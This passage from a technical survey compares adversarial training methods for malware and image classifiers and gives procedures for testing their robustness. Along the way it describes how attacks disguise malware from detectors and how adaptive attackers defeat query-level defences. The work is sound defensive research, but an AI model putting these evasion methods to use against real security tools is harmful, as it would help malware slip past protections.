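Averaged over the eight rows, the detectors caught 64 of 100 apps without hardening, 66 after Coordinate Greedy training, 69 after Salt and Pepper training and 86 after training on the test attack. With so few apps, small differences may be chance. But Coordinate Greedy training lowered the neural network's detection by 11 and 8 apps in the two permission tests, so unrealistic examples may hurt detection. Training on the test attack (last column) is the most favourable case for realistic training, because the detector had already been trained on the same trick in other apps. The result also shows that realistic examples can help without any search.

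Dyrmishi and colleagues got a different result on botnet traffic, which comes from computers that an attacker controls remotely. They used two gradient-based attacks for adversarial training, PGD and FENCE, but only FENCE produced valid records. They trained neural networks on recordings of three botnets and tested them with 100 steps of FENCE. Without adversarial training, the networks caught 0%, 85% and 71% of the disguised records. After training with either PGD or FENCE, they caught 100% for all three botnets.

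PGD training also harmed ordinary detection less than FENCE training did. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this with the ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random botnet record a higher score than a random normal one. For the Virut botnet, the AUC was 0.80 without adversarial training, 0.79 after PGD training and 0.72 after FENCE training.

The perfect scores need some caution because the attack altered only botnet records, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. The AUC wouldn't show this, since it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. FENCE also follows gradients, so gradient masking could make it fail. A query-only attack restricted to valid records would have been a useful check.

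### Why unrealistic examples work in some cases

Looking for an explanation, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the direction and size of the changes. They compared directions using the cosine between the changes that two attacks made to the same input. They measured size by dividing the length of the change by the distance from the input to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means that the change was as long as that distance.

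On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved records in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.97. Both also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. PGD's records were invalid, but they exposed the same weakness as FENCE's, so training on either kind could correct it.

Their malware experiment had the opposite outcome. The detector was a random forest that used 24,222 features of Windows programs. The test attack, AIMED, uses a genetic algorithm to choose ten changes to make to a program file. The forest has no gradients, so the team ran PGD on a substitute neural network with a similar ability to detect malware. They also made examples with MoEvA2, a genetic search that changes the features directly, and ran it both with and without rules about how features depend on each other. Each method supplied altered versions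 of the same 1,500 malicious programs.

| Training examples | Examples that satisfy the feature rules | Malware caught under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | – | 76.3% |
| PGD on a substitute network | 0% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.2% |

PGD's gain of 0.6 points amounts to about six of the roughly 1,000 malicious programs in the test. Searching without gradients didn't help by itself, since both versions of MoEvA2 did slightly worse than no hardening. Satisfying the rules didn't help either. The rules covered only some of what makes a program work, so a list of features could pass them all without belonging to any working program. Raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for PGD or MoEvA2.

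The attacks' changes also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't show that only real programs make useful training examples here. The attacks other than AIMED moved programs only about 2% of the distance to the nearest harmless program, while AIMED moved them 42 times that distance. The directions had little in common, with an average cosine of 0.39. MoEvA2 mainly changed features that count how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program imports. Larger changes to the import features might have helped even if no real program matched them exactly. Training on AIMED examples also had an advantage because the test used AIMED.

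Before a long training run, a trainer can compare perhaps a few hundred realistic examples with examples made from the same inputs by an attack that needs less compute. If that attack changes the same features by similar amounts, it may be a usable substitute. If not, Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that making more examples with it won't help.

### Gradients and queries compared on malware detectors

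Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report a much larger difference between the two sources of examples. In their antivirus study, they hardened one detector with ordinary gradient-based examples and another with AutoRobust. AutoRobust uses a reinforcement-learning attacker that makes only permitted edits to reports of what a program did. They then trained a new attacker of the same type against each detector. They repeated the comparison for a detector that identifies a malicious program's family. The table gives the attacker's success rates.

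| Training | Malware or harmless, 1,000 edits | Malware or harmless, 2,000 edits | Malware family, 1,000 edits | Malware family, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 73.8% | 80.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gradient-based examples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

All the detectors still classified about 99% of unaltered reports correctly, so AutoRobust's gain did not come from flagging everything as malware. Changes in what the detectors relied on also suggest a real improvement. The team used a tool that finds the smallest part of a report that leads to the same decision. Before AutoRobust training, these parts were dominated by file names, which an attacker can change without affecting what the malware does. After training, registry keys mattered more, and so did the system functions that a program looks up, which the attacker may not replace.

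The results in the table don't isolate the effect of using queries instead of gradients. AutoRobust's attacker made only feasible edits, while the gradient attack could produce entries that no program would generate. AutoRobust's attacker also wasn't strictly query-only, because it read 32 numbers from one of the detector's internal layers and used the explanation tool to find influential entries. The test attacker had the same design and permitted edits as the one in AutoRobust training, but the detector trained on gradient-based examples had never faced either. The paper gives no settings for the gradient attack, such as its step size or perturbation budget, so that attack may have been weak.

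The results therefore show that training on permitted edits can protect very well against those edits, but they don't show how well a gradient attack limited to the same edits would work. They also come from only three malware families, which the team ran without a network connection. An attack success rate of 0% means only that one trained attacker found no successful attack.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested each hardened detector against both a gradient attack and a query attack. Their detector converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network. Each month, they trained it on a fixed set of older programs plus 500 new ones, then tested it on malware from the following month. They made gradient examples by running PGD on the images, which changes almost every pixel without checking whether the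 corresponding program would still run.

The query-made examples came from MalGuise, which redirects function calls through added code that doesn't change what the program does. After each change, the attack uses the detector's score to choose which calls to redirect, with 40 trials at each of up to six stages. The table gives averages over five months and three limits on false alarms. In the two PGD rows, both old and new programs were altered during training.

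| Training examples | Success of PGD at 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

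Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other. MalGuise's success rate fell from 12.9% to 10.2% with PGD training at 8/255, but the rates varied by seven to nine points between months, so the difference may be chance. MalGuise training left the detector completely vulnerable to PGD. This vulnerability matters less for a malware detector, because an attacker has to deliver a working program and can't freely alter the pixels of its image.

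Query-made examples worked much better when only the new malware was altered. Altering the old malware as well (last row) lowered MalGuise's success by only 1.9 points, cut the detection of unaltered malware by more than half and made training take 77 times as long as without hardening. Altering only the new malware (the row above) lowered MalGuise's success from 12.9% to 5.1%, hardly affected ordinary detection and took about half an hour longer. There was little room for improvement, because the unhardened detector already resisted most attacks. Against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes, the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

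Li and colleagues suggest that altering the old malware worked badly because MalGuise's changes are specific to each program and don't carry over to newer ones. They also replaced the original malware with the altered versions instead of adding them, so the detector in the last row had no unaltered malware, old or new, to learn from. This may be another cause. Keeping the originals, as AutoRobust and REPLICANT do, might avoid much of the loss.

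The team also made all the MalGuise examples once, against the detector before hardening, but made new PGD examples from the current weights at every training step. This put MalGuise training at a disadvantage, because its query-made examples didn't keep up with the changing model. New rounds of MalGuise might lower the attack's success further, although each would require another half-hour of attacks on the new malware.

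### How much variety helps

Realistic examples can also be too similar. Dyrmishi and colleagues think that TextFooler trained better models than DeepWordBug partly because its examples were more varied. They scored each attack by how widely its successful examples were spread in the language model's internal representation, and TextFooler scored 72% higher for positive film reviews. However, the score adds up the examples' distances from their centre instead of averaging them, so an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher score even if its examples are no more varied.

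McFadden and colleagues provide better evidence because their two training attackers chose from the same code fragments, so their examples were equally realistic. One was REPLICANT, the reinforcement-learning attacker described earlier. The other was APG, a greedy attack that ranks the fragments by how much they should help an app evade the detector and adds the best ones. The team hardened seven Android malware detectors with each attacker over 15 rounds, then tested every detector with both.

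The paper calls both attackers white-box because they had unlimited access to the detector's scores and features. But REPLICANT's attacker used no gradients of the detector, so it was score-based. For linear detectors, APG ranked fragments by their weights, which are the gradient, and for neural networks it ranked them by scores. The experiment therefore mostly compares two ways to choose edits rather than gradients with queries.

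The table shows attack success rates after training on each attacker's examples. The first two detectors are linear and the last four are neural networks.

| Detector | REPLICANT attack, REPLICANT training | REPLICANT attack, APG training | APG attack, REPLICANT training | APG attack, APG training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
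| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

On average, REPLICANT training protected better than APG training even against APG, which succeeded 16.3% of the time after REPLICANT training and 35.6% after APG training, although an attacker usually does worst against a detector trained on its own examples. This advantage comes almost entirely from the two linear detectors. Averaged over the other five, APG succeeded 19.0% of the time after REPLICANT training and 20.0% after APG training. The REPLICANT attack succeeded against the same five 10.2% of the time after REPLICANT training and 57.7% after APG training. For most detectors, then, only REPLICANT training also protected against an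 attacker whose examples were not used in training.

McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety in the examples. APG is deterministic and tends to use the same small set of fragments within each round, while REPLICANT's examples come from every stage of its training. On a linear detector, each fragment has nearly the same effect on every app, so a greedy attacker would add mostly the same fragments to all of them. Training would correct the weights of those fragments but leave others for the attacker to use in the next round. This may explain why APG training failed completely on the ordinary SVM.

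The number of examples could also explain part of the difference. REPLICANT's 15 rounds produced about 52,000 new examples in the one setting where McFadden and colleagues report a count, but they give no count for APG. If APG produced far fewer, REPLICANT-trained detectors had more examples to learn from, however varied those examples were. Training detectors on equally large random samples from each pool would separate the effect of number from that of variety.

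REPLICANT training also reduced performance on unaltered apps more than APG training did. In the first month after training, the average F1 score on these apps was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after APG training and 74.8 after REPLICANT training. SecSVM's score fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8 after REPLICANT training. A detector that flags more apps as malware will stop more attacks but usually lose some F1, so part of the apparent robustness could come from extra false alarms.

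This can't be the main explanation on some detectors. RAMDA's F1 score was 79.6 after REPLICANT training and 77.5 after APG training, and the REPLICANT attack succeeded against it 16% of the time instead of 87%. The random forest's F1 was only 2.2 points lower after REPLICANT training, and the attack succeeded 1.9% of the time instead of 77.4%. Since the edits were equally realistic, the difference on these two detectors must come from which combinations the attacker tried and how many it collected.

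## Testing whether the classifier is harder to fool

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the search was poor, and the success rate doesn't show which. A better search can only find more errors, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the true value is generally intractable, even for very small networks. Testers therefore have to try as hard as they can to fool the classifier, and most mistakes they make will cause it to look more robust than it is.

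### A test in six steps

1. Set aside inputs that play no part in training, in choosing the checkpoint or in tuning the settings. For malware, keep variants of the same program together, so that the classifier hasn't already seen a near-copy of a test program.
2. Measure accuracy on the unaltered inputs, and compare it with the same model trained without adversarial examples. For a detector, fix the alarm threshold here and keep it for the later steps.
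3. Run the training attack again, from scratch, against the final weights. If the attacker is a learned policy, train a new one.
4. Add attacks that search in other ways. A good set contains a white-box attack where gradients exist, a random search on the scores, a label-only attack and a transfer attack.
5. Repeat the attacks with smaller and larger perturbation budgets, and with query budgets far above the one in training.
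6. Repeat everything with new random seeds, both for the attacks and for the training run.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes most of these steps in a longer checklist for avoiding mistakes that had undermined published defences. It warns against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. It also recommends attacking a similar model without the defence. If an attack can't fool that model, the tester learns nothing from its failure against the hardened one.

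The ban on reusing inputs applies only to the classifier. A real attacker can study the program they want to disguise, so a tester may let the new attacker practise on the test inputs.

An input should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50, each alone leaves 70% accuracy, but using both leaves 50%. Averaging the two results would give 70%, which overstates the classifier's robustness.

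Random seeds for the attack and for training need different treatment. A tester who runs an attack five times on an image keeps the most harmful result, as an attacker would. For five models trained with different seeds, the tester reports the average and spread to show whether the method works reliably. The number of test inputs also limits precision. With 1,000 inputs and a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about three points either way, so a one-point lead in a single test is weak evidence that one model is more robust.

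### Why stored adversarial examples overstate robustness

The adversarial examples from training are a weak test because the classifier has already learned from them, though checking them takes only one query each. Altering new inputs with the same attack policy is also a weak test. A detector can learn to recognise that policy's typical changes in any program, as AutoRobust's early rounds showed, and still be evaded by an attacker who retrains, as in MalGAN. In their antivirus study, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore reported the success rate of a new attacker trained against the final detector.

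Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the training attack. That attack may have been the strongest available before training, but it probably no longer is, because the model has adapted to it.

### AutoAttack as a standard suite

For images, AutoAttack covers much of the fourth step. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) fixes the settings of AutoAttack's four attacks in advance, so that a tester can't weaken them through poor tuning. The first attack, a form of PGD, runs once for 100 steps. The second, another form of PGD, and the third, which searches for the smallest harmful change, each run for 100 steps against each of nine rival classes. The fourth, Square Attack, can make up to 5,000 queries.

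If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, testing an image that resists every attack takes the equivalent of roughly 10,700 forward passes. Testing 10,000 such images takes 107 million, about as many as two epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein applied the AutoAttack suite to 49 published models with deterministic outputs. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

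The two forms of PGD use different losses, which can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss, because the network's raw scores were so large that the gradient of that loss vanished. Its accuracy was 41.16% under the other form and 47.99% under Square Attack, which needs no gradient.

For example, suppose three classes have raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient becomes exactly 0. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. In this example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the multiplication.

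Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and later work supports this. Yao, Bielik and colleagues built a tool that tailors the attack to each model (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*). It tries combinations of attacks, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that blocks the gradient. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14 it did about as well, usually in half the time.

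AutoAttack also assumes that perturbations stay within a norm ball, so it can't test a malware detector against permitted edits. For that test, the tester has to assemble a varied set of attacks by hand.

### Success plotted against queries

Comparing two classifiers by the attacker's success rate at only one query budget can give the wrong ranking. In this invented example, the success rate depends on the number of queries per input.

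| Queries | No hardening | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 35% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 85% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 33% |

A tester who stopped at 100 queries would choose A, even though training has only made A's errors slower to find. The attack still fails on two thirds of B's inputs after 100,000 queries, but its success rate might have levelled off because the search gets stuck, so the tester should confirm the result with a different kind of attack.

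The average number of queries per successful attack is a poor substitute for this curve. Suppose an attack fools all 100 test images before hardening, using 500 queries on average, and afterwards fools only the 20 easiest, using 150 on average. The average has fallen although the classifier is much harder to fool. The curve should show successful attacks as a share of all attacked inputs. For a learned attacker, the tester should also report the queries used to train it. REPLICANT used 3.6 queries per app after long training on substitute detectors.

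Testing with too few queries can also hide a real improvement. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, a label-only boundary search, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and on one trained with PGD examples. After 1,000 queries, the average Euclidean change to the image was 3.42 on the ordinary network and 3.73 on the PGD-trained one, a difference of 9%. After 5,000 queries, it was 0.41 and 0.75, a difference of 83%. At 1,000 queries, most of the change still came from the attack's distant starting point, which had little to do with either network's robustness.

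### The p-robustness theorem

AutoRobust includes a theorem that seems to offer more than a test result. In the theorem's setup, an attacker edits a program and receives a reward of 1 if the program evades the detector within a set number of steps, and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, the detector is robust with probability p if and only if the optimal attacker's expected reward is 1 − p.

When every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the success rate, so the theorem equates robustness with the optimal attacker's failure rate. This is correct but close to a definition. If the detector always gives the same answer to the same report, each malicious program either has a permitted sequence of edits that disguises it or has none. An optimal attacker finds such a sequence whenever one exists, so its success rate, 1 − p, is the share of programs that have one. That share also depends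 on which edits are permitted, the number of steps and the kinds of program in the test.

A tester has only a trained attacker, and reinforcement learning with neural networks doesn't guarantee an optimal one. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the risk. If 40 of 100 programs can evade the detector but the trained attacker succeeds with only 10, the tester would estimate p at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write of guaranteeing a probabilistic level of robustness, but their success rates of 0% to 1.6% would support a guarantee only if somebody proved that the attacker was optimal.

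The number of trials adds a separate uncertainty. If an attack succeeds with probability q on each input, it fails n independent times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 300 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an attack fails in all of 300 independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds on at most about 1% of inputs of that kind. With n trials and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 100 trials give 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%. Thirty restarts on each of ten programs don't count as 300 independent trials, and neither do 300 slight variants of one piece of malware.

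The 1% bound applies only to the attack in the test. In the example with 40 vulnerable programs, a very weak attacker might fail 300 times in a row even though a better one would succeed 40% of the time. More trials with the weak attacker would only give a more precise estimate of that attacker's success rate. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion, while an attacker looks for that failure directly.

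### Symptoms and likely causes

Some patterns in the results suggest that the test or the training has gone wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Query attacks find errors that gradient attacks miss | Gradient masking, or a badly tuned gradient attack | Change the loss, add restarts, and replace any layer that blocks the gradient |
| Success stays well below 100% at a very large perturbation budget | A faulty or stuck attack | Try the attack on an unhardened model, then try another kind of search |
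| The model resists the training attack but not others | It has learned that attack's habits, or the training edits were incomplete | Train with more varied attacks or a fuller list of edits |
| Success jumps when the attack restarts from new points | Each run explores too little of the perturbation set | Add restarts until the success rate levels off |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls | The perturbation budget is too large, the share of adversarial examples is too high, or a detector flags too much | Check altered inputs by eye, adjust the mixture, and compare detectors at equal false-alarm rates |

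Croce and colleagues built a check for the first symptom into AutoAttack. It prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. At the time, the only model on their leaderboard that set off the warning was the k-winners-take-all network described earlier, which also showed the fourth symptom. A warning doesn't always mean that accuracy collapses. On the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack alone still left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack.

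For images, the second symptom has a simple explanation. If the attacker may change each brightness value by half its range, every image can become the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey a single label, so with ten equally common classes it must be wrong at least 90% of the time. An attack that succeeds less often at this budget must have missed some errors. If the attacker may change each value by its full range, any image can become any other, and the attack should succeed 100% of the time.

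This reasoning doesn't apply to the query budget, because at a small ε, success may level off well below 100% when many images really are robust. It also doesn't apply to programs when the attacker can only add code, since no amount of added code is certain to outweigh the parts that make a program malicious.

### Defences at the query interface

A service can also resist query attacks by limiting queries, adding noise, altering its scores or looking for suspicious sequences of queries. These measures make adversarial examples harder to find but don't remove them from the model. An attacker who obtains the weights, or who succeeds with a transfer attack, doesn't have to search through the interface. If the tester introduces such a defence and adversarial training together, either could be the reason attacks succeed less often. The tester should therefore measure both the ordinary and the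 hardened model, each with and without the defence.

*Closing the Gap*, by Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, reports that adding strong noise to CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by almost 13% against PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump for randomised classifiers, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 30%. An attacker can also reduce the effect of noise by averaging repeated answers. Averaging 100 answers cuts the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01, so noise mainly multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs.

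Zimmer and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is low. A label-only attacker has to search near the decision boundary, where two classes are tied and so neither can have a probability above one half. The classifier is confident about most ordinary images, so it adds no noise to them. Against PopSkipJump, the method raised robust accuracy by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most 2%.

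This defence needs a separate test when combined with adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that most networks hardened under the maximum norm are underconfident, so the defence could add noise to many more ordinary images at the same confidence threshold. Zimmer and colleagues rescale their models' confidence first, which should reduce the problem.

A defence that alters the model's scores can fail once the attacker knows about it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, examined a defence that adds a wave to the correct class's lead, so that a step towards an error often looks like a step away from it. On ImageNet, the defended model kept 61.7% accuracy under an ordinary attack. When they let the attacker reverse direction whenever progress stopped, accuracy fell to 41.5%. They designed a replacement that adds jumps to the reported scores, which make both directions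 unreliable. They acknowledge that the replacement has no effect on label-only attacks, because it leaves the predicted label unchanged.

### When attacks and defences both adapt

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested a defence that does affect label-only attacks. It stores queries it has flagged as suspicious and compares each new image with the most recent of them. If the two are too similar, the service returns the second most likely class instead of the most likely one. A fixed version uses one similarity threshold, while an adaptive version is trained by reinforcement learning to set the threshold for each query. The attackers could also learn to adjust their settings, and in the harder tests they could rotate, crop or brighten images to make their queries look less alike.

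The team used HopSkipJump and BAGS, a label-only attack that takes partly random steps along the decision boundary. Each attack could use up to 5,000 queries to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts on CIFAR-10. "Hardened" means trained partly on PGD examples.

| Attack and defence | BAGS, ordinary model | BAGS, hardened model | HopSkipJump, ordinary model | HopSkipJump, hardened model |
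|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default attack, no defence | 5% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive attack, no defence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Default attack, fixed defence | 0% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| Adaptive attack, fixed defence | 93% | 81% | 85% | 86% |
| Both learning, best result for the attacker | 5% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Both learning, best result for the defender | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

With its default settings, BAGS almost never succeeded against the hardened model, but with learned settings it succeeded every time. The fixed defence looked nearly perfect until the attacker adapted to it. When both sides learned, the attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the hardened model and 23% against the ordinary one, so hardening still seemed to help. With only 100 attempts, though, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

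Adversarial training looks useless in the rows without a defence, mainly because the team counted an attack as successful if its Euclidean change was below 3. That is six times the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. After 5,000 HopSkipJump queries, the average change was 0.41 on the ordinary model and 0.75 on the adversarially trained one, so a limit of 0.5 would probably have shown a difference between them. On MNIST, with the same threshold of 3 and no defence, adversarial training lowered the default HopSkipJump's success rate from 73% to 30%.

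How well the learned defence worked also depended on which attacker it had been trained against. Another team's adaptive attack, OARS, succeeded 65% of the time with HopSkipJump against the hardened CIFAR-10 model when the defence had been trained against a different attacker. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced this to 7%. Such a defence therefore needs testing with attackers it wasn't trained against, just as a hardened model does.

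Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.69% to 87.76%. When no attack was under way, the adaptive defence lowered it by at most about one more point, so adding the defence had little effect on ordinary users.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone can't protect a system that answers queries, and that it needs an active, adaptive defence as well. Their experiments support this for the models they tested, but their formal argument doesn't prove it in general. The argument relies on the proof that HopSkipJump converges if the model always answers truthfully, and assumes that the point the attack reaches is close enough to the original to count as a success, which the proof doesn't show. If the nearest error lies outside the perturbation set, truthful answers can't lead the attacker to an error inside it. Present models still have errors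 inside the set for many inputs, which is a practical reason to add a defence at the interface. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also note that such a defence stops only attackers who send queries, while adversarial training applies to any example within the same norm, however the attacker found it.
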